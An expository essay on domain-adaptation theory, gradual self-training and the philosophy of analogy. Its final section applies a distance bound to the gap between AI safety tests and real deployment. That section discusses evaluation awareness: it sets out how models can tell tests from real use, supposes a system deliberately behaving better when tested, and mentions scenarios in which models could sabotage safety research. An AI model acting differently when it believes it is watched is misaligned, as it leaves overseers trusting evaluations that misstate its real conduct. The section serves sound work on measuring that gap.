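Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the formula with *d* = 1,601 and A = 0.715, chosen to resemble their product reviews. The cut-off *d*/A² is therefore about 3,130. With 10,000 source cases, 1,000 target cases give α = 0.27, so one target case counts for about as much as four source cases. With 2,500 target cases, α is 0.73 and one target case counts for about as much as eleven. The table compares the best mixture with the simpler choices, using the expression without constants.

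| Labelled target cases | Best α | Limit, best α | Limit, source only | Limit, target only | Limit, all cases equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 4.00 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| 2,500 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Training on a hundred target cases barely changes the limit, although the same hundred would have been enough to estimate the existing filter's error to within 0.14. With 2,500 target cases, adding ten thousand source cases lowers the limit only from 0.80 to 0.79. Training on both samples does much better than training on either alone only for a fairly narrow range of target sample sizes.

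The numbers are useful only for comparing one row or column with another, because the expression omits constants that make a large difference. With the theorem's own constants, the same A, 10,000 source cases and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is about 340,000 target cases instead of 3,130. In the experiments, the α that minimised the simplified bound also gave a low test error in every plotted case, so the shape of the trade-off seems to be right even though its scale is not.

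Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second cut-off, writing that a small enough amount of source data should be ignored even when target cases are few. Their formula instead gives such data a small weight. For any m_T below *d*/A², the best α is less than 1 however few source cases there are because, as explained above, the first bit of weight moved to the source gains √(*d*/m_T), which is more than the A it loses. With 1,000 target cases and only 100 source cases, α is 0.96.

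All this assumes that the provider knows A, and A contains λ. Now that there are target labels, the provider can at last estimate λ. Tian builds a simple procedure on this. If the estimated distance plus the estimated λ is below a constant times √(*d*/m_T), pool all the cases with equal weight, and otherwise throw the source data away. Constants aside, the resulting rule exceeds the best target error by at most

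√[*d*/(m_T + m_S)] + the smaller of A and √(*d*/m_T)

For thresholds on a line, with 100 labelled messages from the user and 10,000 from the group, the limit is 0.03 if A is 0.02. With the user's messages alone, it would be 0.1. If A is 0.5, the limit is 0.11, so a misleading source does little harm.

However, the estimate of λ is itself uncertain by about √(*d*/m_T), the same uncertainty the provider would face in learning from the target cases alone. A few target labels can therefore reveal a λ large enough to do damage, but they can't show that λ is much smaller than √(*d*/m_T). The source data would be most valuable when λ is very small.

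### Many small steps

The source and the target are often the two ends of a series in which each domain is close to the one before, as when mail changes from month to month, sensors age, or AI systems come in successive generations. Splitting a large shift into many small ones does not necessarily make it harmless.

A chain of intermediate domains does not tighten the bound on a fixed rule's target error. For any two rules in H, the rate at which they disagree changes at each step by at most half the HΔH-divergence between the neighbouring domains. These changes sum to the total change from the first domain to the last, so by the triangle inequality the divergence between the ends is at most the sum of the divergences along the chain. Ten steps with a half-divergence of 0.05 each still allow a total of 0.5, which raises the bound by as much as one jump of 0.5 would.

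If the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and shifts right by 0.05 ten times, the target is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5. For thresholds, the half-divergence is 0.05 between neighbours and 0.5 between the ends. The ten small distances add up to the direct one, so the provider learns nothing more from measuring them than from measuring the direct distance. In other series, the steps add up to much more than the direct distance. If the share of newsletters rises every December and falls every January, the sum of the steps grows every year while the distance between one February and the next stays near 0.

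The joint error λ also adds up along the chain. If the best rule in H for each domain is wrong 1% of the time, λ is at least 0.02 for each pair of neighbours, so ten steps add at least 0.2 to the bound. A single step from the first domain to the last could add as little as 0.02, if the same rule is best in both.

Intermediate domains help only if the provider learns or checks something at each one. How much they help depends mostly on whether labels are available in those domains.

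### A chain with labels at every step

Suppose that in the moving-interval example the correct threshold moves along with the interval, from 0.5 to 1.0. A provider who keeps the original threshold is wrong on about half of the target. A provider who receives labels after each step and resets the threshold is wrong on about 5% of each new domain until its labels arrive, and the error doesn't build up from step to step. Testing the filter without retraining it also keeps the limit on its error from building up. If the provider tests the current filter on 1,000 labelled cases at every step, its error in the next domain is at most the measured error, plus 0.04 for sampling error, plus one step's half-divergence and λ, with nothing added for earlier steps.

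The provider can see what λ was for all the earlier pairs of neighbouring domains, but no labels from the next domain exist yet, so it still has to assume that λ for the next pair will be similar.

Learning under slow change, or drift, is an older subject than domain adaptation, and its basic trade-off is easy to derive in the same rough form as above. Suppose the provider gets *n* labelled messages a month, and no rule's error changes by more than γ from one month to the next. Training on the last *k* months gives *kn* labelled cases, but the oldest of them are *k* steps away from the coming month, and the average distance is (*k* + 1)γ/2. Without constants, the excess error is at most

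√[*d*/(*kn*)] + (*k* + 1)γ/2

A longer window reduces the first term and raises the second. The best window length, *k*, is about the cube root of *d*/(*n*γ²). For thresholds with ten labels a month and γ = 0.01, that gives ten months and a limit of 0.1 + 0.055 = 0.155. For the weighted-word rules with 1,000 labels a month and the same drift, it gives 25 months and a limit of 0.38.

At the best *k*, the limit is close to 1.5 times the cube root of *d*γ/*n*, so halving it requires drift eight times slower or eight times as many labels a month. The limit doesn't depend on how many months have passed since the provider began. After fifty years the domain may have nothing in common with the first one, and the filter will still be about as good as it was in the second year.

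This argument needs every step to be small, whereas *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) limits only the sum of the steps. It defines cumulative drift as the total of the distances between consecutive joint distributions of inputs and labels, and compares the learner at each step with the best classifier for that step. One large jump then counts the same as many small steps of the same total length. The paper's theoretical discussion assumes that the total stays moderate relative to the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the total should therefore not be much above 100, which means an average step not much above 0.01.

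Both kinds of theory depend on the learner finding out the right answers afterwards, which doesn't happen in many of the applications that motivate domain adaptation.

### A chain without labels

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied the case where only the source has labels and each later domain provides unlabelled inputs. In their method, gradual self-training, the current classifier labels the inputs of the next domain. A new classifier learns from those labels (known as pseudo-labels) as if they were correct, and then labels the domain after that.

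A classifier can learn from its own labels when the inputs shift in small steps. Consider again thresholds on a line, but with a gap between the two groups. Inputs with the label 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, inputs with the label 1 lie between 0.6 and 1, and the learner always puts its threshold in the middle of the gap, at 0.5. Both groups now move right by 0.05. The old threshold still gives every input the correct pseudo-label, so retraining on these labels moves the threshold to the new middle of the gap, 0.55. After ten such steps the threshold is at 1.0, and every pseudo-label along the way has been correct. The original threshold of 0.5 mislabels half of the target, because the whole group with the label 0 has crossed it. Self-training directly on the target would not help, because the old threshold labels every input there 1, which gives the learner no second group to separate.

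Without the gap, as in the moving-interval example, the pseudo-labels always change exactly at the old threshold, so the threshold never moves, and after ten steps it is wrong about half of the inputs. The steps are just as small as before, but the method worked with the gap because each step was smaller than the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest inputs.

Kumar and colleagues assume the same in their main theorem. Every domain must have some linear rule, possibly a different one each time, that gets most inputs right with a margin. The share of each label must stay constant. And between neighbouring domains the inputs of each label must move by less than the margin. They measure this movement by the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the farthest that any input has to travel when one distribution turns into the other in the most economical way. Let *r*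 be the step divided by the margin. If a classifier has loss *a* in one domain, then after self-training its loss in the next is at most

2*a*/(1 − *r*) + (lowest loss of any rule there) + (a sampling term)

The loss counts every mistake as 1 and also charges something for correct answers that fall inside the margin, so it is never less than the error rate. After T steps, with unlimited unlabelled data and an initial loss of α₀, the limit becomes

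[2/(1 − *r*)]^(T+1) · α₀

The bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step is half the margin, the bound grows by a factor of 4 per step, and an initial loss of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.26 after three steps and a vacuous one after four. Smaller steps don't prevent this, because the factor never falls below 2, so the same initial loss gives a vacuous bound after nine steps of any size. Four steps give the tightest bound for crossing a total distance of two margins, and even then the loss can grow by a factor of 1,024.

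The exponential growth in the bound can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues construct a series of domains, all satisfying the assumptions, in which the loss at least doubles every two steps until it reaches a half. Even when the domain doesn't change, self-training T times can raise the loss to T + 1 times its initial value. Each step can therefore add to the loss, so self-training is worthwhile only when the domain changes.

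A stronger assumption removes the growth. Suppose the inputs of each label form a round, bell-shaped cloud, the two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, and in each step their centres move by at most a quarter of their smallest distance from the origin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data and a good starting classifier, self-training then finds the best possible classifier for every domain in the series. The shape of the unlabelled data determines the boundary, so earlier mistakes don't carry over. They exclude clouds that come closer together than a step, because two clouds that stayed put would then look the same as two that had changed places.

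They tested the method on three datasets. The first was synthetic Gaussian data. The second was handwritten digits, rotated by 0–5 degrees in the source, increasing to 55–60 degrees in the target. The third was portraits of American high school seniors, which the model had to classify by gender, with source photographs from 1905–1935 and target photographs from 1969–1973. The figures are accuracies on the target.

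| Method | Clouds | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, unchanged | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled method uses the intermediate domains too, but not their order, and on the digits this makes a difference of 50 percentage points. Regularisation, meaning anything that pushes the network towards simpler solutions, is also necessary. In the line example, it corresponds to putting the threshold in the middle of the gap. Without regularisation, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8% in an otherwise identical comparison, and more data did not make up the difference.

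Another experiment used the same rotated digits as source and target, but with mixtures as the intermediate domains. The first contained 95% nearly upright digits and 5% digits at 55–60 degrees, the next 90% and 10%, and so on through twenty steps. The probability of any set of inputs changes by at most 0.05 from one mixture to the next, so any half-divergence between neighbours is at most 0.05. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, and adapting directly to the target reached 33.0%. Each step was small in the sense of the Ben-David bound, but the new images had turned by about 55 degrees at once, and the classifier could not label them. For self-training, then, it matters how far each input moves, and moving only a few inputs at a time does not help.

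### Better bounds and better methods

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential with a sum. For *n* unlabelled inputs in each of T domains, and an average distance Δ between neighbours, their limit on the target error is, without constants and logarithms,

source error + TΔ + T/√*n* + 1/√(*nT*)

TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, and T/√*n* is the accumulated error of learning from pseudo-labels. With 10,000 inputs per domain, the second term is 0.1 after ten steps and 1 after a hundred. The assumptions are also milder than those of Kumar and colleagues. The classifiers and the loss must not change too abruptly between nearby inputs, but no step has to be smaller than a margin, and a large step only lengthens the path.

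The improved bound, however, no longer shows why the intermediate steps should help. It rests on a lemma that the error of any one classifier changes between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. If the source classifier is kept unchanged along the whole path, the lemma implies that its target error is at most its source error plus the same constant times TΔ, which is the triangle inequality again. This bound has no T/√*n* term, so in this form it is no worse than the bound for adapting at every step.

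The mixtures of digits show another gap in the bound. Wang and colleagues allow a family of Wasserstein distances, including the average distance that inputs have to move. By that measure, moving a twentieth of the images all the way is as far as moving every image a twentieth of the way, and the chain of mixtures is as short as any path from source to target can be. The bound is therefore at least as favorable for the mixtures as for the gradual rotations, although self-training gained 55 points on the rotations and almost nothing on the mixtures. Distances that give more weight to long moves do separate the two chains, and the one Kumar and colleagues use, the farthest distance any input has to move, separates them most sharply.

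In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the target error first falls and then rises as the number of steps T grows, on all four datasets. In their bound, if the path length is fixed and constants are ignored, the remaining terms are smallest at fewer than one step. Their formula for the best T therefore reduces to the smallest number of steps that covers the distance, given a maximum average step size. The bound accounts for the harm done by too many steps but not for the benefit of the first few, which has to come from the margin, a quantity the bound doesn't include. The later *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) keeps the path length TΔ as the central term.

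The distance also compares joint distributions of inputs and labels. A provider with only unlabelled mail can compare the inputs of successive months but can't compute Δ, so the path length includes the part of λ that nobody could measure.

Recent work has mostly focused on methods. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, address the problem that pseudo-label errors compound along the chain even when the learner discards the least confident tenth of the labels. Their learner trains on two neighbouring domains at once and gradually shifts weight from the older to the newer, much as α shifts weight between source and target above, except that the classifier itself produces the labels for both domains. They report gains of between 0.9 and 11.2 percentage points over the next best method on four datasets. *Transfer learning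 via interpolating structures* (2026) also names the shift accumulated along the chain and the spread of pseudo-label errors as important factors in gradual self-training.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, treat the series of domains as a continuous movement. A network learns the direction in which the representations of the inputs move from one domain to the next. To keep the meaning of the labels from drifting, the method also moves the labelled source examples to the current domain and requires the original classifier to still label them correctly. On rotated digits, three methods that adapt directly to the target reach 44–52% accuracy, gradual self-training reaches 83.8%, and the new method reaches 97.0%. On the portraits, the corresponding figures are 72–74%, 82.6% and 87.6%.

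This anchoring checks every step, but it uses source labels that the method itself has moved, so the check will still pass if the true labels move in some other way. If the two groups on a line exchange labels at the fifth step, for example, the classifier keeps following the groups and misclassifies every input from then on. This can't happen in the usual benchmark, because a rotating digit keeps its label. A provider that follows a user's mail for ten months without any labels can't rule it out, but one labelled message a month would soon reveal the change.

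## Do the bounds measure the strength of an argument from analogy?

Each part of an argument from analogy has a counterpart in the Ben-David bound. The source error measures how well the rule works in the source domain. The divergence term measures how unlike the two domains are, but it counts only differences on which rules in H could disagree. The joint error λ measures how well any single rule could work in both domains. People who argue by analogy usually take for granted that such a rule exists. In Thomas Reid's argument that other planets have inhabitants, assuming a small λ corresponds to assuming that life depends on the same conditions everywhere.

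### Which similarities count

Nobody has an acceptable general rule for which similarities are relevant to an analogy. In the bound, the choice of the hypothesis class H determines which ones count. Even numbers were excellent evidence about odd numbers when H contained only thresholds, but the bound no longer gave a guarantee once H contained a rule that depended on whether a number is even.

Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, gives a more practical example. In a set of handwritten digits, the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. If H contains the rules "1 if this pixel is dark" and "always 0", the half-divergence is at least 0.6. If the pixel is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, we can drop it from the description, which removes its contribution to the divergence. Corfield adds that if we count the time and place of observation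 among the inputs, all learning involves covariate shift, because new cases always come from a later time. Whether two domains differ therefore depends partly on how we describe them.

Corfield connects this with what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Suppose that every emerald observed before some time *t* has been green. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and was observed before *t*, or if it is blue and was not. The observed emeralds are then also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these contradict each other about emeralds first observed after *t*. Goodman asked why we may project green but not grue, that is, extend the first regularity to new cases but not the second.

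To put the riddle in the terms of the bound, let the source be the emeralds observed before *t* and the target the later ones, and let each rule predict an emerald's colour. If H contains the rules "always green" and "green before *t*, blue afterwards", the two rules never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, so the half-divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If H contains only "always green" and "always blue", they disagree about every emerald in both domains, so the divergence is 0. The bound for "always green" is then λ, which is 0 if the later emeralds are green and 1 if they are blue. Leaving out the grue rule moves the whole risk from the divergence to λ.

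We therefore have to justify leaving out the time of first observation. Goodman argued that colour words are "entrenched" in our language because people have projected them successfully in the past. Corfield thinks more than vocabulary is involved, since we know enough mineralogy and optics to see no way that the time of first observation could affect a stone's colour. He also observes that we would be much less confident about dropping a variable if the problem had the same numbers but meaningless variable names. The measurable terms of the bound would be the same in both versions, so our extra confidence in the original must come from what we believe about H and λ.

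Mahdaviyeh and co-workers note that theoretical work on transfer has assumed a known hypothesis class, whereas in practice people also choose the class, for example by tuning a neural network's architecture. An engineer could therefore try several classes and report the one with the smallest divergence, which would make the analogy look stronger without any new information about the target's labels.

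### Similarity in bits

Murena (2022), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, measures how useful a source is by the number of bits it saves in describing the target. The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest code that produces it. Nobody can compute the ideal version of this quantity, so Murena fixes a particular code. To describe a target case, which consists of a problem and its solution, we first describe a model M and then describe the case with the help of M. A source model M_S is reusable to degree η if

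min [ K(M) + K(case | M) ] ≥ η + min [ K(M | M_S) + K(case | M) ]

where each minimum runs over all the target models under consideration. In words, knowing the source model shortens the best description of the target case by at least η bits.

Suppose we learned from the source to form a plural by adding *s*, and this is also the best model for the target case "film, films". Without the source, we have to describe the model in full. With it, we need only one bit to signal that we are reusing the model, so we save K(M_S) − 1 bits. For "mouse, mice", the shortest model adds *ouse* in the singular and *ice* in the plural to the same initial letter. Murena concludes that the source model is not reusable here. In his code, a new model takes one bit more to describe with a source than without one, because we must first signal that we are not reusing the source model.

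The number of bits saved is closer than the bound to what people mean by the strength of an analogy, and it makes sense for a single pair of words, without a random sample. But calculating it requires the target's solution, and someone who already knows the plural of "film" doesn't need the analogy. λ has the same problem. Murena describes the work as a first step towards predicting whether a source will help.

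The result also depends on the code, much as the divergence depends on H. Indonesian forms some plurals by doubling, as in *orang* (person) and *orang-orang*. Murena finds that a source model that turns a doubled word into a single one is not reusable for the pair "orang, orang-orang", although the pair shows the same relation in reverse. His code lets a learner reuse a model unchanged or start from scratch. If it also let the learner swap the two halves of a model, the source model would be useful.

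Cornuéjols's lecture slides *Transfer Learning* use description lengths to choose between rival analogies. In one puzzle, *abc* becomes *abd*, and the task is to decide what *iijjkk* should become. Cornuéjols assigned a length in bits to concepts such as letter, group, sequence and successor, then added up the bits needed to describe each possible answer.

| Answer | Rule | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| iijjll | Replace the last group by its successor | 35 |
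| iijjd | Replace the last group by the letter *d* | 62 |
| iijjkl | Replace the last letter by its successor | 67 |
| iijjkd | Replace the last letter by *d* | 68 |
| iikjkk | Replace the third letter by its successor | 72 |
| iijjkk | Replace every *c* by *d* | 85 |

The answer with the shortest description is also the one people preferred when experimenters asked them to rank the answers. But Cornuéjols concedes that the lengths are an arbitrary choice and should reflect what the reasoner already knows. Someone who had never thought of *ii* as a group would need a longer description for the first answer, and might prefer another.

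### Whether the source has to be good

In the slides, Cornuéjols also rejects the common beliefs that transfer works better when the source rule is better and when the domains are closer. His evidence comes from a method called TransBoost. *Transfer Learning by Learning Projections from Target to Source* (Cornuéjols, Murena and Olivier, 2020) introduces it with a system that recognises poppy fields in satellite images. The same system could detect cancer if we knew how to translate a biopsy image into a satellite image in the right way. TransBoost keeps the source rule fixed and searches for such translations. It accepts a translation if the source rule, applied to the translated cases, does better than chance on labelled target cases. It then gives more weight to the cases that translation got wrong, searches again, and combines all the translations in a weighted vote.

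The experiments used artificial time series from two classes, one trending slightly upward and the other slightly downward. In one set of experiments, Cornuéjols chose the source rule at random, without regard to the task. The rule applied to series of 40 measurements, while the target series had 70. In one setting, a classifier trained on the target data alone had an error of 48%, and TransBoost with the random source rule had an error of 6%. TransBoost had the lower error in five of the six settings shown, and in the sixth both had an error of 8%. Cornuéjols concludes that neither the quality of the source rule nor its closeness to the target matters as such. The source rule acts as a bias that restricts which target rules the learner considers, and the important choice is the set of allowed translations, which must not be too rich. If every translation were allowed, the learner could map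 each labelled case to some source input for which the source rule gives the right label, and would learn nothing about new cases.

The translations probably contained much of the knowledge about what was relevant, just as H does in the Ben-David bound. Each translation fitted a line with one bend to the series, and the slope of such a line shows the trend that distinguishes the two classes. The method also needs labelled target cases, and the main experiments supplied 300 of them.

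A student project that Cornuéjols reproduces in the slides shows why the labels matter. The students took a rule that tells handwritten zeros from ones and applied it to sevens and eights, expecting it to classify sevens as ones and eights as zeros. It was wrong about 70% of the time, and reversing the pairing worked better. Without labels for the sevens and eights, the students could not have known that the resemblance they saw was misleading. They also found that training a linear classifier on the labelled target digits did better than TransBoost.

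Cornuéjols and colleagues prove a bound for a single translation. Apart from sampling terms, the target error is at most ω(source error), where ω is a non-decreasing function that they assume links the two tasks. They use ω because a divergence is hard to define when the inputs in the two domains have different forms, as satellite images and biopsies do. Many everyday analogies also connect inputs of different forms, so the Ben-David bound does not apply to them. The assumption is flexible enough that ω can be almost flat if even a random source rule works after translation, and the source error then has almost no bearing on the target error.

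### What an upper limit leaves out

Even where the parts match, their sum doesn't measure how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A bound of 0.4 is compatible with any target error from 0 to 0.4, and it assigns no probabilities to these values. The theorem's confidence level covers only the uncertainty from sampling. Given a value for λ, the rest is deduction, so the uncertainty typical of analogies lies entirely in the assumption about λ. If a provider is 70% sure that λ is below 0.05, that 70% is the closest thing to a strength of the analogy, and it doesn't come from the theorem.

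A high bound also does not show that an analogy is weak. For the wide source interval and the narrow target, the bound was 0.905, but the actual error was 0.05. A high bound means that the error could be large for some target at this distance, which is not evidence that it will be large for this one. A low bound is more informative, if there is good reason to believe the assumed λ.

The theory also assumes random samples, and many analogies rest on a single case. Reid, for example, knew of only one inhabited planet. With one labelled case and 95% confidence, the allowance in the ordinary guarantee is 1.36 even for a single rule fixed in advance. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Yet one case can be very strong evidence. Corfield imagines seeing an unfamiliar animal in an African rainforest and noticing that it is suckling its young. He would believe a great deal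 about its anatomy, physiology and genetics, because he knows about mammals. But if the first twenty animals of the species all had a bald patch in their fur, he would suspect a skin disease before he took the patch for a feature of the species. Counting cases would rank the inference about the bald patch as the stronger of the two.

Analogies in mathematics may involve nothing to sample. Corfield retells Pólya's account of how Euler noticed that sin *x* / *x* resembles a polynomial and factorised it like one, which gave him the correct value π²/6 for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. The same step fails for tan *x* / *x*, because that function becomes infinite at some points. The strength of Euler's analogy depended on whether this property mattered, and a distribution over functions would not have helped him decide.

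### Mechanisms and the extrapolator's circle

The Ben-David bound also has no term for causal knowledge. Corfield contrasts two generalisations, that all the coins in his pocket are silver and that all emeralds are green. He can put a copper coin in his pocket, but he cannot make a blue emerald, and this is part of why we extend the second generalisation to new cases and not the first. Similarly, if we believe that certain inputs cause the output, we expect a rule based on them to keep working when the distribution of the other variables changes. In the bound, such knowledge can enter only as a reason for choosing H or for believing that λ is small.

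In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, the philosopher Daniel Steel considers how knowledge of causes can support such a belief. He discusses a problem called the extrapolator's circle. To know that an animal is a good model for the effect of a chemical on people, we need to know that the chemical acts similarly in both. But if we knew how it acts in people, we would not need the animal. Estimating λ is circular in the same way, and the impossibility theorems show that unlabelled data do not provide a general way around the problem.

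Steel's solution is to learn the mechanism in the animal step by step, then compare animals and people only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on foods such as maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant, so the two species support opposite conclusions about people. Liver enzymes convert the poison into a reactive compound that binds to DNA, and other enzymes neutralise this compound. Mice neutralise it much more effectively than rats do. Human livers resemble those of rats at this stage, so rats are the better guide. Researchers can make this comparison with human liver tissue, without first finding out how many people get cancer from the poison.

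This method avoids the circle because an intermediate stage can be observed in the target when the final outcome cannot. For the spam filter, the counterpart would be evidence of how the new user reaches a verdict, such as whether they open newsletters or delete them unread. That would distinguish the dissenter from the user who agrees with the group, although their inboxes look alike. However, the method depends on knowing the mechanism and the stages at which the species tend to differ. It also shows which animal is the better model more readily than it gives a figure for the human cancer rate at a given dose, whereas the bound is at least a number.

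External validity is the usual term in medicine and social science for whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Julian Reiss argues in *Against External Validity* (2019) that posing the question this way encourages poor reasoning about evidence, because we begin with a finding and ask how far it extends. He would begin with the claim about the target and ask what evidence it needs, with the original study as one item among others. For aflatoxin, we would ask whether it causes liver cancer in people, and consider human tissue and cancer statistics alongside the experiments on rats.

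The Ben-David bound has the structure that Reiss criticises, since it starts with the source error and adds allowances to it. His objection is strongest where target evidence is easy to get. If the new user marks a hundred messages by hand, the provider can test the filter on them directly, whatever the source was like. The objection is weaker where no target evidence exists yet, as when the provider is about to open its service in a country where it has no users. The provider then has to start with its existing users' mail, and needs some other reason to believe that λ is small, such as knowledge of how people come to regard a message as spam.

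## Can the distance between an AI system's tests and its deployment be measured?

A company about to release an AI system is in much the same position as a provider about to open in a new country. It has many test results but no evidence yet from real use, and it needs to know how often the system will misbehave once people depend on it. The system stays the same between testing and deployment, so the simpler bound from the start of the derivation is enough.

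### A bound for one fixed system

The tests are the source domain and real use is the target. An input is a situation, meaning everything the system receives, including its instructions, the user's messages, files, and the results of any tools it calls. An error is misbehaviour, such as lying to a user or helping with a crime. Let S be the share of test situations in which the system misbehaves, and T the share of real situations in which it does.

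A fixed system responds to identical inputs in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities, whether or not they belong to a test. If the same acts count as misbehaviour in both domains, S and T can differ only because some situations are more common in one domain than in the other. For a system without randomness, the situations in which it misbehaves form a single set, and S and T are the probabilities of that set in the two domains. They differ by at most half the L1 distance, also called the total variation distance:

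|T − S| ≤ total variation distance

The same limit holds for a system that acts partly at random, because such a system is a mixture of deterministic ones. The bound has no λ because it does not compare the system with an ideal rule. It does assume that the same act gets the same verdict in both domains. If deleting a file counts as harmless in a sandbox but harmful when the file holds a customer's records, we have to add the probability that the verdicts differ.

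A system's gap equals the full distance if it misbehaves in exactly those situations that are more common in real use than in tests. In his Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that Volkswagen programmed engines to activate their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide.

### Evaluation awareness as an estimate of the distance

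Nobody can compute the total variation distance between two collections of conversations, for the same reason as with email. But any method of telling tests from real use gives a lower bound on it. If a detector labels each transcript "test" or "real use" with balanced error *e*, the distance is at least 1 − 2*e*, as in the estimate of the H-divergence.

The AI system can itself be the detector that distinguishes tests from deployment. Its ability to tell that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, matters especially because a system can deliberately behave better in tests only if it can recognise them.

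A detector's failure to tell tests from deployment doesn't show that the distance between them is small. Measurements of evaluation awareness can therefore undermine a safety claim that rests on tests, but they can't supply the upper limit on distance that such a claim needs.

Many studies report only the area under the ROC curve. The detector scores each transcript, and the curve plots the share of tests it catches against the share of real transcripts it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area *a* is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. The half-divergence that the detector shows is J, the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, where a guessing detector would lie.

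If the curve is concave, the area under it, *a*, is at least the area under two straight lines joining the corners to the point where the curve is furthest above the diagonal. If that largest gap is J, the area under the lines is (1 + J)/2, so J is at most 2*a* − 1. Because the curve never rises more than J above the diagonal, *a* is also at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so J is at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)). An area of 0.83 therefore means a half-divergence between 0.42 and 0.66.

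### Can models recognise tests?

The figure of 0.83 comes from a 2025 benchmark by Needham and co-workers, who showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was the highest area overall, and that the highest for agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions with tools, was 0.95. Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another. The areas ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus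 4.6.

Li and colleagues say this method gives an upper limit on evaluation awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The same figures give a lower limit on the distance between the domains. That limit would still hold if a model deliberately gave wrong answers, although it would be lower than if the model had answered honestly.

The identity of the model in a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. The judges were therefore partly detecting the model's style, which is not a difference between testing and real use. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which probably don't match any company's traffic.

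Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had access to OpenAI's traffic for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used GPT-5.2 to produce the transcripts and, in separate calls, to judge whether each was a test. The traditional tests ranged from mathematics questions to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified came from users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

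In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to make tests harder to recognise. They summarised tasks from logs of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran the tasks again in a simulated environment, with another model playing the user and the tools. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. If a model scores each transcript and picks the one with the higher score, the share of pairs it gets right equals the area under the curve.

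| Study | Detector and comparison | Result | Half-divergence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needham and co-workers | Best model, all transcripts | Area 0.83 | 0.42–0.66 |
| Needham and co-workers | Best model, agentic tasks | Area 0.95 | 0.68–0.90 |
| Li and colleagues | Weakest models | Area 0.76 | 0.31–0.52 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Area 0.89 | 0.53–0.78 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, traditional tests | 98.9–100% of tests flagged, 5.38% of real use | 0.94–0.95 |
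| Souly and colleagues | Opus 4.5 preview, simulated ordinary tasks | 62% of pairs correct | 0.13–0.24 |

The distance depends on which tests we mean. Souly and colleagues also ran scenarios in which the model could sabotage AI safety research, and models could still tell these from real use. They distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from awareness that comes from the task. Their simulation mostly removed the first kind, but the second remained because models noticed that the scenarios were more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary programming work.

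### Test results compared with behaviour in real use

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour in tests with misbehaviour after release. One test used difficult production prompts, chosen because they had previously led models to misbehave. Another was a simulated deployment. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model labelled the replies and later labelled real replies in the same way. The rates in the last two columns are per 100,000 replies.

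| Category | Unsafe answers to difficult prompts | Forecast from simulated deployment | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

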